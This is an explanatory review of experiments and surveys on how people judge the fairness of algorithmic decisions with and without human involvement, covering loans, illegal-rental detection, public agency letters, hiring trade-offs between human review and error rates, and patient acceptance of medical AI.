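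Exploratory analyses suggested that oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. This reaction is understandable, because if an employee looks at only some applications, similar applicants may get different treatment.

An email explaining how much each factor had counted and what changes would have led to approval greatly improved ratings of the information Kim received. The chance to contest the decision also raised perceived procedural fairness, a large effect by the usual conventions (partial eta-squared = 0.14). Some of this increase was nearly automatic, because one of the seven statements was about whether decisions could be corrected, and participants who had just read about an appeal naturally agreed that they could.

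Appealing to the same system raised ratings of procedural fairness about as much as appealing to a new human reviewer, though participants rated human review higher on ethics. When the system reconsidered, Kim could raise objections and add information, whereas the human reviewer decided afresh from the original information. The benefit of adding information in one appeal may therefore have offset the benefit of a new human reviewer in the other. Ratings for having a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two types of appeal, but stayed below zero, so participants still didn't think Kim had much of a say.

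According to the loan researchers, Lyons and colleagues (2022) showed each participant several kinds of appeal. Participants rated an appeal that let them add new information as the fairest, and said it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it. A mortgage applicant might well prefer a fast review by software to a human review that takes six weeks.

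In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants in the loan experiment asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about the overseer, and 13 said that a human should always make the final decision. But 47 praised the speed of a process without humans, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. The overseer may have had little effect on average partly because participants disagreed about whether they wanted one.

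### Landlords, civil servants and an illegal-rental detector

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), Yurrita and a partly different team later tested a larger role for the human. They chose a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and began by interviewing 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists and could therefore imagine it being used against them.

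The researchers sorted the landlords' comments into three qualities that make a decision-maker trustworthy: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity (sticking to acceptable principles). Nineteen of the 21 judged ability by who was deciding, and many wanted AI to flag suspicious addresses and a civil servant to catch its mistakes. Thirteen judged benevolence the same way. For integrity, 20 cared about how the decision was made, and wanted to know which rule they had broken rather than a computer's estimate of how likely it was that they had broken one. Nine also cared where the data came from.

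An experiment with 223 other people then tested these features. In one version, AI checks a reported address and its result triggers a warning letter to the owner. In the other, a civil servant evaluates the AI's result and decides whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the AI applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

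Only having a human decide had a clear effect. Participants rated the civil servant with AI as more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity than AI alone, and rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. That is more than twice the gap between high human involvement and AI alone in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. Benevolence ratings were still below zero on a scale from −3 to 3, at −0.49 for the civil servant with AI and −1.68 for AI alone. The researchers suggest these ratings were low because people can't switch to another provider when a public authority decides, or because a warning letter seemed too harsh.

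Fixed rules made no significant difference to perceived integrity, although nearly all the landlords had brought them up. Perhaps the landlords imagined receiving the letter themselves and wanted to know what they had done wrong, while survey respondents were considering a stranger's flat and didn't much care how the software worked.

The fairness effect might be inflated. Participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, and they had to justify several of their answers in writing. It is hard to credit software with goodwill, so answering five questions about it may well have made participants more aware of the human's absence than they were when they finished the story.

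The researchers also report that perceived ability and integrity mediate the effect on fairness ratings. But all these ratings may reflect one overall opinion of the decision-maker. People who gave a high rating on one quality probably did so on the others, and the three qualities together account for 71% of the variation in fairness ratings.

In the same interviews, the landlords said that to contest a warning they would need help making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*). A civil servant who approves letters in a back office would provide little of this, but someone who answers the phone might provide a lot, even if they had no part in the original decision.

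### Reasons instead of a human

If people want to know why they were refused, an agency could tell them without adding a human. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* on 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. The study came from the same Max Planck institute as the policing and schools experiment. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's programme in psychology. Participants then read the official decision.

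The human was barely there. One version of the letter carried an official's signature, and the other had no signature and stated that the decision was entirely automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The daycare refusal, for example, came in five versions:

- no reason at all
- a statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for allocating places
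- the criteria, plus the fact that the daycare centres she had named were full
- the criteria, plus the statement that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away

Henning and Langenbach averaged ratings of how fair the decision was and how appropriately the office had treated the applicant. Without reasons, the signed letter scored about 0.58 points higher than the automated one on a seven-point scale. Individual reasons raised both scores, but raised the automated letter's more. Explaining what had caused the decision added about 0.8 points to the signed letter's score and 1.2 to the automated letter's, which shrank the gap to 0.17. Explaining what would have changed the decision shrank it to 0.21. General criteria and the empty reference to regulations also raised scores, but left gaps of nearly half a point or more.

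In the same figures, an automated decision with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without one. On this evidence, a public agency that had to choose between hiring people to sign its letters and giving specific reasons in them would gain more perceived fairness from giving reasons.

Giving reasons didn't work equally well in every case. For the master's programme, the gap nearly disappeared, falling to 0.06 points when the letter gave the cause. For the asylum seeker it fell to 0.18, which is no longer statistically significant but isn't clearly zero either. For daycare a significant gap remained, at 0.26 when the letter gave the cause and 0.36 when it said what the mother could have done differently. Parents may object more to software making decisions about a three-year-old, though the experiment can't confirm that. People also preferred hearing the cause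 in the daycare case, perhaps because telling the mother what she could have done sounds like blame.

These decisions were easy to explain because the reasons were simple, such as a daycare centre being full. Many machine-learning systems combine hundreds of inputs, and nobody can truthfully explain the result in one sentence. An agency could still give a one-sentence explanation, and recipients would probably find the decision fairer even if the explanation was false. Henning and Langenbach also compared a human with a machine but didn't test a human using a machine, so their results don't show what a human adds when the AI already gives good reasons.

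### Why the results conflict

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that people value having a human decide but don't much value having one supervise. Yurrita and colleagues propose this in the holiday-rental study, where the human received the AI's advice and then decided. They point out that the human in most earlier experiments supervised the AI instead. They also cite Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), who described a human supervising every algorithmic decision and found no significant gain in fairness. The table compares these results.

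| Experiment | What the human does | Fairness compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Analyses every case, then decides | 0.56 points higher |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Has the final say but usually follows the AI | 0.20 points higher |
| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Evaluates the AI's result, then decides | 1.25 points higher |
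| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Decides only when the AI is unsure | No detectable difference |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Supervises every AI decision | No significant difference |

The pattern fits this explanation, but others fit almost as well. In the holiday-rental story, an owner gets a warning only if a civil servant decides to send it. In the loan story, the bank can reject applicants, possibly including Kim, without any employee looking at their cases. People may mainly want a guarantee that somebody will look at their case before anything bad happens to them, and care less about whether that person is called a decider or an overseer. The null result from Wang, Harper and Zhu counts against this, since a human supervised every decision in their study. But it is only one result, and supervising could mean anything from rereading the file to watching a screen.

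The loan and rental experiments also differ in the decision, the institution and the questions asked before the fairness rating. None of the experiments in the table changed only whether the human decides or checks, so they can't settle whether that difference matters.

Wording could explain a good deal of these results. In the loan story, participants first read that the process combines AI with human expertise, then read about the cases the AI settles by itself, and learn only at the end what the human does. Yurrita and colleagues suggest, in the loan experiment, that people may sort decision-makers into "human" and "not human", and count the whole process as not human if the AI goes first. Their later result makes this less plausible, because the AI also went first in the rental story. If people do sort this way, they seem to go by who finishes. The description of the AI-only process may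 matter just as much. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that the official "cannot override" the computer, which sounds worse than saying that the process is automated.

Some participants may not have noticed the human. In the loan experiment, one attention check asked what the loan was for and the other told people to tick a particular answer, so a participant could pass both without remembering the bank employee. The slightly lower ratings for consistency suggest that some did notice, but this is weak evidence. Participants in the rental experiment were much more likely to take in who did what, because they saw a diagram of the process and a worked example as well as the text. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used their only attention check before the stories began, but ratings of expected accuracy differed between their procedures, so a fair number of people must have read the descriptions.

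The loan study probably had too few participants to detect a small effect of human oversight. The researchers planned for a difference of about half a standard deviation between groups, but the low-involvement procedure, the closest match to their overseer, beat AI alone by only about 0.13 standard deviations. They also used a strict significance threshold because they were testing 11 hypotheses. With that threshold and 267 participants, a rough calculation gives them only about a 4% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would have detected even an effect as large as that of high involvement only a little more than half the time.

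So the two experiments hardly contradict each other. The loan result is compatible with a true effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, which includes a small benefit from light oversight, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. Adding an employee for borderline cases probably won't make a bank's customers feel much better about being rejected.

The size of the effect also depends on whether people see one procedure or several. In all four experiments described in detail here, each participant read about and rated a single procedure. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt instead chose between two hiring systems on the same screen, which makes the absence of a human hard to overlook. Yurrita and colleagues report that public employees in Nagtegaal (2021) preferred combining a human with an algorithm on complex tasks only when they saw that option next to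 a purely human one.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because the rental experiment found its large effect with separate ratings. But the two formats correspond to different real-life situations. A legislator or voter comparing two proposals faces much the same forced choice, and is likely to prefer the proposal with more human involvement. Kim, however, sees only the bank's email, so the employee who handles borderline cases can't affect how fair the rejection seems unless the email mentions that employee.

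## How much accuracy people would give up for a human

None of the experiments on loans, holiday rentals and public agencies told participants how often each procedure made mistakes, so people who rated a human higher may have expected a human to make fewer. In mid-2026, Wang and colleagues gave 1,919 American job seekers an error rate and varied it separately from who made the decision, which shows whether the job seekers would still want a human who made more mistakes.

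### What the job seekers chose

Each job seeker chose one hiring system from each of eight pairs. The systems had six randomly drawn features. Two were who decides and the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%). The other four were the presence or absence of a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation on request from the start, a human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

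The table shows each feature's average effect on a system's chance of winning a comparison. The last column gives the cut in wrongful rejections that would have had the same effect, based on each percentage-point cut raising that chance by about 0.014.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of winning | Equivalent cut in wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides after AI advice (instead of AI alone) | +0.287 | 20 points |
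| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | 20 points |
| Human decides after AI screening (instead of AI alone) | +0.257 | 18 points |
| Human re-review after rejection | +0.156 | 11 points |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | +0.129 | 9 points |
| Explanation | +0.128 | 9 points |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | 5 points |

Sampling error is only about 0.01 either way, so the human's lead over the four extras isn't due to chance. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, although that figure is rough because each person made only eight choices. Three quarters of the sample said an AI had evaluated them before, and they valued the human about as much as everyone else did (0.269 against 0.282). Experience of AI hiring doesn't seem to have made people more or less accepting of it.

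These job seekers valued the bias audit least, but it is the only one of the safeguards that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers who use such software. The law also makes employers tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but according to Wang and colleagues, the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

### A worse human against a better AI

Suppose an AI deciding alone wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, while a recruiter who decides with AI advice wrongly rejects 30%. The two systems are otherwise identical. With nothing to separate them, each would win half the time. The human adds 0.287 to the recruiter's chances and the extra errors take away 0.285:

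$$\Pr(\text{recruiter wins}) \approx 0.5 + 0.287 - 0.285 \approx 0.50$$

About half of the job seekers would pick the recruiter over the AI even though the recruiter turns away 20 more of every 100 qualified applicants. They were choosing who would judge their own applications, and picking the recruiter triples a qualified applicant's stated risk of being wrongly rejected.

Wang and colleagues give almost exactly this comparison as an example of what respondents saw, except that the recruiter's system also came with an explanation. The explanation adds another 0.128, so respondents should choose the less accurate system about 63% of the time.

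This arithmetic assumes that the effects can be added together, which is nearly true. Having a human mattered slightly less in systems that made many mistakes, and allowing for this puts the AI a point or two ahead, which is still close to a tie.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading average effects as rates of exchange, and the result doesn't show that the typical job seeker would give up 20 points of accuracy for a human. If half of all job seekers always chose the human and the other half always chose the lower error rate, the recruiter and the AI would tie again, even though nobody would be trading accuracy for a human. Real job seekers are probably somewhere in between, but each made only eight choices, which is too few to place them individually. The highest error rate tested was 30%, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people would still choose a recruiter who wrongly rejected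 60% of good applicants.

Choosing the recruiter also doesn't always mean accepting a higher risk for oneself, because the displayed error rates are averages over all qualified applicants. Someone with a four-year gap in her CV might reasonably think that software will treat her worse than average and that a person would listen to her explanation. The option with the recruiter could then be safer for her, despite its 30% error rate.

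### Do people want a human because of the errors?

The most obvious reason to want a re-review is that it can reverse a mistake. If that is why people want one, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues call this the error-correction account. The rival account is that people value procedure at least partly for its own sake, for instance because it treats them with respect, so its value needn't depend on how often the system errs.

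If job seekers believe that a re-review reverses half of all wrongful rejections, they should expect it to save 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10 of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30. At 0.014 per percentage point, the re-review should then be worth about 0.07 at the low error rate and 0.21 at the high one. It was actually worth about 0.15 or 0.16 at every error rate.

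The size of the effect is as awkward for the error-correction account as its steadiness. By the same conversion, a perfect re-review that rescued every single applicant would be worth only about 0.14 to someone facing a 10% error rate. Respondents valued a re-review of unknown quality at 0.15. (This stretches the conversion below 10%, where the researchers had no data, and people might find an error-free system especially attractive.)

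Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether each feature's effect was steady. Finding no significant change would not have been enough, because a noisy study can easily miss a real one. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in a feature's effect would be too small to matter. A feature passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its change lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

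| Feature | Change in effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-review after rejection | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Human evaluation from the start | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

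The limit of 0.05 is strict enough for the re-review, which would pass even at 0.03. It is loose for the bias audit, whose entire effect was only 0.068, so the audit's value could have grown by half between the lowest and highest error rates and still passed. But the error-correction account made no sharp prediction about the audit anyway, because an audit checks which groups the errors affect, not how many errors there are.

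The advantage of human involvement over AI alone varied with the error rate, but not in a way that supports the error-correction account. It was 0.285 when systems wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20%, and only 0.239 at 30%. If people wanted a human to catch mistakes, the advantage should have been largest at 30%.

The drop may also come from measuring in percentage points. People seldom choose a system that wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, whether a human or an AI runs it, which leaves less room for a gap between the two. When Wang and colleagues used a logistic model, which works with odds instead of percentage points, the drop was no longer significant (p = 0.21). They decline to conclude that people value a human less as errors rise, and that seems right.

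People's preference for a human is also hard to explain as a wish for someone to catch mistakes. The error rate on the screen described the whole system, so a respondent who took it literally should have assumed that a 30% rate already accounted for any mistakes the recruiter had caught. On that reading, the human would not lower the rate any further, yet people still wanted one.

Of the two arrangements that involve a human, only the one where a recruiter gets AI advice on every application lets the recruiter rescue someone the AI would reject. Job seekers preferred it to AI screening by just 0.030, and the preference didn't grow with the error rate, so rescuing people may not have been their concern. This is weaker evidence than the re-review result because the description of AI screening was easy to misread.

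### Other explanations for the steady effects

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways in which error correction could still matter. Applicants may expect an employer whose system turns away 30% of good applicants to be just as careless with appeals, so that there would be more errors to fix but a smaller share of them fixed. Or applicants may take the offer of a re-review as a sign that the system's true error rate is lower than the one displayed. The experiment can't exclude either possibility, because respondents learned only that a re-review was available.

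Respondents may simply have counted each system's good points and picked the one with more. This would produce similar effects at every error rate, even among people with no opinion about what a re-review is for. The pay suggests that respondents spent about five minutes on the whole survey, which isn't long for eight detailed comparisons. The option of a human evaluation from the start also mattered just as much when a human was already making the decision as when AI decided alone, although one would expect it to matter less. This isn't conclusive, because some respondents may have taken the option to mean a human working without any AI. Respondents did consider the error rate, which affected their choices as much as anything else did.

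The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people want safeguards in proportion to the number of mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that people want safeguards out of concern for dignity or respect, because the researchers didn't measure that concern.

### Observers care less about who decides

People judging decisions about others show a far weaker preference for humans. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed about 9,000 Americans in the summer of 2022. Half considered who should decide which defendants stay in jail before trial, and the rest who should approve bank loans. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers. In one randomly assigned group, every pair consisted of a human and an algorithm.

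The profiles listed three error rates. For the jail decision, these were the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. The loan profiles gave the equivalent rates for unpaid loans and wrongly refused applicants. The computer drew all the rates at random, so humans and algorithms performed equally well on average.

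Respondents chose the human over the algorithm about 54% of the time for jail decisions and 52% for loan decisions, gaps of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. An algorithm could close the jail gap fairly easily, since a crime rate 8 points below the human's was enough, on a scale that ran from 10% to 50%. By the same arithmetic as in the recruiter example, job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study would choose a human with AI advice over AI alone about 79% of the time.

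The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this contrast to whether respondents were watching a decision or were its target. The human decision-makers in Bansak and Paulson's study worked without AI, and polls such as Quinnipiac's question on medical scans suggest that most people prefer a human and AI together. Their survey is also four years older and predates ChatGPT. Three of the facts in each profile were percentages, which may have made respondents think more about performance. Neither team randomly assigned people to imagine themselves as the applicant or as a bystander, which would settle the matter.

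Bansak and Paulson also asked respondents whether humans or algorithms do better in the real world. In the jail scenario, 40% said that human judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and these respondents chose the human 63% of the time. Another 33% said the same of algorithms and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. A good part of the preference for humans may therefore be a belief that humans perform better, which people keep even when shown figures to the contrary. Respondents also rated the human's performance higher than the algorithm's when the figures were equally good.

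This casts doubt on the claim that people value having a human decide for its own sake. If observers mentally adjusted the numbers in the human's favour, job seekers may have done so too, and may have accepted a 30% error rate partly because they didn't believe a recruiter would do that badly. However, respondents gave these opinions after making their ten choices and may have been justifying those choices.

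The average also hides a political difference. In the jail scenario, Republicans favoured the human by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

Respondents gave little weight to racial equality. They valued closing a 20-point gap between the white and minority error rates about as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. Yet when asked directly, 26% named equal error rates as their top priority for jail decisions, while 20% named low error rates. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, likewise found that support for algorithms with more equal results across groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. People who call something important may not be willing to give up much for it, which is a reason to be careful with polls that ask about safeguards one at a time.

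### Explanations against accuracy

The same thing happens with explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain on whether an AI's decisions should be explainable in non-technical terms.

In one study, 261 Americans rated how important explanations were for AI systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The decisions included whom to hire and who gets a flu vaccine. Average importance was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. The job seekers also valued explanations steadily. On its own, this result would suggest that people insist on explanations.

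Participants then had to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a later sample of 1,344 that matched the US population on age, sex and race. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though people had rated explanations most important under those same conditions.

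The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is odd, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Participants probably used the slider to show their rough priorities, not to choose between two real systems. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

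In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two British citizens' juries of 18 people spent five days considering four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but outside healthcare they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but if the pattern holds, how much accuracy the public would give up depends on what is being decided.

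Nussberger and colleagues also tested whether a human in the loop makes explanations less necessary. They told half of 170 participants that the AI only made recommendations to a human, and the other half that it decided on the human's behalf. Both groups gave explanations a median importance rating of 4 out of 5. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, too, people valued explanations at least as much in systems with a human as in systems without one.

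### Would people act on these choices?

Job seekers in the experiment couldn't turn down both systems, and no job depended on their answers. Re-reviews also had no downside for them, whereas a real one might take weeks. Outside a survey, many people will use a system they dislike. Wang and colleagues asked whether employers have the right to decide with AI, and the average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, just below the midpoint. Intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24, just above the midpoint.

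One question asked whether AI hiring was legitimate and another asked whether people intended to apply, so the gap between the averages doesn't mean much. The individual answers are more useful. About 150 people, or 7.8% of the sample, doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. This group is small, and the two answers usually went together (a correlation of 0.65), but it is large enough to make application numbers an unreliable sign of approval, especially as 35% of the sample were unemployed and may have felt they had little choice.

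More surprisingly, how strongly people favoured the human in the eight choices was barely correlated with whether they intended to apply to employers that use AI (0.14 at most). A measure based on eight choices is noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but people may also clearly prefer a human without feeling strongly enough to give up a job over it.

Evidence from other subjects is mixed on whether hypothetical choices predict behaviour. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarians how willing they were to share their social media data with researchers, and nine months later invited the same people to do it. Of 769 people, 62% agreed and 21% completed the process. Stated willingness predicted who would take part only moderately well (a correlation ratio of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Handing over years of Facebook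 data is more trouble than applying for a job, so this may be a harsh test. Kmetty and Stefkovics also cite studies in which hypothetical choices closely matched real ones.

The best evidence from actual hiring seems at first to contradict the findings about job seekers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some got a human interviewer, some got an AI voice interviewer, and some could choose. Among those given the choice, 78% chose the AI.

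But human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. They were choosing only who would ask the questions, so the result is compatible with a strong preference for human decisions. It does show that people can want a human to decide without wanting a human to do everything else.

Convenience probably explains much of the AI's popularity, since applicants could talk to it at any time, including right after the invitation. Some may also have expected to look better to the AI than to a human. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower scores on language and analytical tests, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes applicants as choosing their interviewer on this basis. Neither motive has much to do with whether AI interviews are fair or legitimate. But 5% of applicants ended their AI interview because they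 didn't want to talk to an AI.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. In the field experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview never completed it. This figure may overstate how many rejected AI, because candidates who were more motivated to find a job were more likely to complete the interview, and many of those who didn't might have skipped an interview with a human as well.

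The preference for a human may also fade once people have a result. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler, in which nearly 250 people went through a simulated online application and learned whether they had got the role. Their fairness ratings didn't seem to depend on whether the decision came from an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm, though with so few people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. But a review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. Rejected applicants may not care much who made the original decision,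 but they may still value having a person review it.

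## Medicine: AI alone, doctor with AI, and doctor alone

Every hiring system in Wang and colleagues' experiment used AI, so the only alternative to human involvement was AI alone. Patients usually compare a doctor who uses AI with one who doesn't, because most are used to doctors deciding without it. They can prefer a doctor who uses AI to AI alone and still prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI at all.

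Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients would accept a diagnosis from a doctor working without AI, 45 would accept one from a doctor who uses AI, and 20 would accept one from AI alone. Researchers who compared only AI alone with a doctor using AI would correctly report that adding the doctor more than doubles acceptance. If they instead compared only doctors with and without AI, they would also correctly report that using AI reduces acceptance by a quarter.

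Most studies of patients do not include all three conditions. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024) did, and found that trust was highest for the doctor alone, lower for the doctor with AI, and lowest for AI alone, according to Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*.

Michaela Soellner and Joerg Koenigstorfer of the Technical University of Munich also compared all three arrangements. They gave 452 Americans imaginary skin cancer diagnoses and asked how likely they would be to follow the treatment instructions. HealthExec's *Consumer acceptance of medical AI coming into focus* reports that people were far less likely to follow instructions from AI alone.

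### Patients want a doctor involved

In three studies, support for AI was higher when it assisted a doctor than when it worked alone. In a survey about skin cancer screening by Jutzi and colleagues (2020), 94% of patients accepted AI as an aid to the doctor and 41% accepted AI alone. Palmisciano and colleagues (2020) asked patients and their relatives about neurosurgery, and 47.7% accepted AI-assisted operations while 17.7% accepted fully automated ones. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, cite both results as evidence that patients prefer AI in a supporting role. Karger (2026), in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, cites a mammography study by Ozcan and colleagues in which 71% preferred AI as a second opinion and 4% accepted AI reading the images alone.

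In all three surveys, more people accept AI with a doctor than AI alone, but the share who accept AI alone ranges from 4% to 41%. Differences in the questions may explain much of that range. The two skin cancer figures add up to 135%, so at least 35% of those patients must have accepted both arrangements. The mammography figures add up to 75%, which would fit a question that let people pick only one option. If so, a patient who would tolerate AI alone but prefers a second opinion would count as accepting AI alone in the skin cancer survey but not in the mammography survey.

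Fewer than half of respondents accepted AI in neurosurgery even as an assistant to the surgeon, perhaps because an operation is harder to undo than a diagnosis.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, rich and poor. Patients generally supported hospitals' use of AI, but they preferred doctors to lead the decisions and wanted the AI to be explainable. The respondents were actual hospital patients, whereas most experiments ask healthy people to imagine an illness. But staff gave the questionnaire to whichever patients were convenient to reach, and one or two hospitals can't represent a country. The survey also doesn't show whether patients would rather see a doctor who uses AI or one who doesn't, because a doctor leads the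 decisions in both cases.

### How much a clinician is worth

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people value having a clinician present, using a conjoint experiment with 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits and chose one from each pair. The visits varied in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data it was trained on, and who had approved it.

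| Feature of the visit | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (instead of worse than a general practitioner) | +0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | +0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | +0.184 |
| AI trained on representative data (instead of no information) | +0.119 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | +0.111 |
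| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | +0.078 |

A clinician therefore mattered more than any single form of approval, but less than having a very good AI. By the same arithmetic as in the hiring example, about 64% of respondents should choose a visit with no clinician and an AI that outperforms specialists over one with a clinician and an AI worse than a general practitioner. If the clinician's AI is as good as a general practitioner, about 55% should choose the visit with the clinician instead. These figures are rough because Bracic and colleagues published average effects and didn't test particular combinations.

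The effect of a clinician is well below the 0.287 effect of a human decider among job seekers. A rash matters less than a job to most people, and "worse than a general practitioner" may sound more alarming than a percentage of wrongful rejections. The human's role also differed, since the human in the hiring experiment made the decision, while the clinician in the rash experiment was "present during the visit". Bracic and colleagues treat this clinician as a human in the loop, but respondents never read that the clinician would check the diagnosis, and some may have wanted someone to talk to about their symptoms.

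The instructions made clear that every visit in this experiment involved AI, so respondents could not choose a clinician who worked without it. Some probably would have, since at least 100 of the 3,000 expressed hostility to AI when explaining their first choice.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a similar comparison, from an experiment that varied what people learned about a medical AI device. Learning that a health professional oversaw the device raised the odds that people intended to use it by 47%. If half of people intended to use it without this information, about 60% would with it. Regulatory approval raised the odds by 73%, and high performance, compared with low, by 59%. People who learned of the oversight were also less likely to want a second opinion, perhaps because they felt they already had one. Yet only information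 about the device's performance and an expert's endorsement raised trust in its results. Oversight may have made people more willing to use the device without convincing them that the device itself was better.

### The worry that software ignores what is unusual about you

*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) gives the best-known explanation for patients' resistance to AI, uniqueness neglect. This is the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. For example, a patient might think that software can assess a typical mole but that her case isn't typical.

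Longoni and colleagues first established that people resist medical AI, using both real and hypothetical choices. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) reports that 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis when a human provided it and 26% when an AI did. That is about a third fewer, although most people turned down the human as well. In other studies, people would pay less for care from an AI, and differences in performance affected their choices less when the provider was an AI. A hospital may therefore attract fewer patients by improving its software than by improving its doctors' performance by the same amount.

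Longoni and colleagues then tested the explanation. People who saw themselves as more unique than others resisted AI more strongly, and a mediation analysis linked resistance to uniqueness neglect. Concern about uniqueness neglect disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider who made the decision.

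These three results are stronger evidence than the mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the situation and the resistance went away. They also suggest that involving a human isn't the only way to remove the resistance, since describing the care as personalised had the same effect. That is slightly worrying, because a leaflet can easily call care "personalised" whether or not the software takes any more account of the patient.

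The result for other patients matters for interpreting opinion polls, because a question about "patients" could produce answers more favorable to AI than a question about "you".

Researchers usually cite the result on AI as a support in favour of a human in the loop, but accounts differ on what the human did. In their own summary, Longoni and colleagues describe AI that supports a decision a human makes. NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, instead describes an automated provider that offered extra input from a physician, who could have been overseeing the AI or merely commenting on its result.

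### When the AI is better than the doctor

Patients may also resist AI because they expect it to make more mistakes. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reexamined Longoni and colleagues' data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had performed equally well in the past. When participants knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred the AI.

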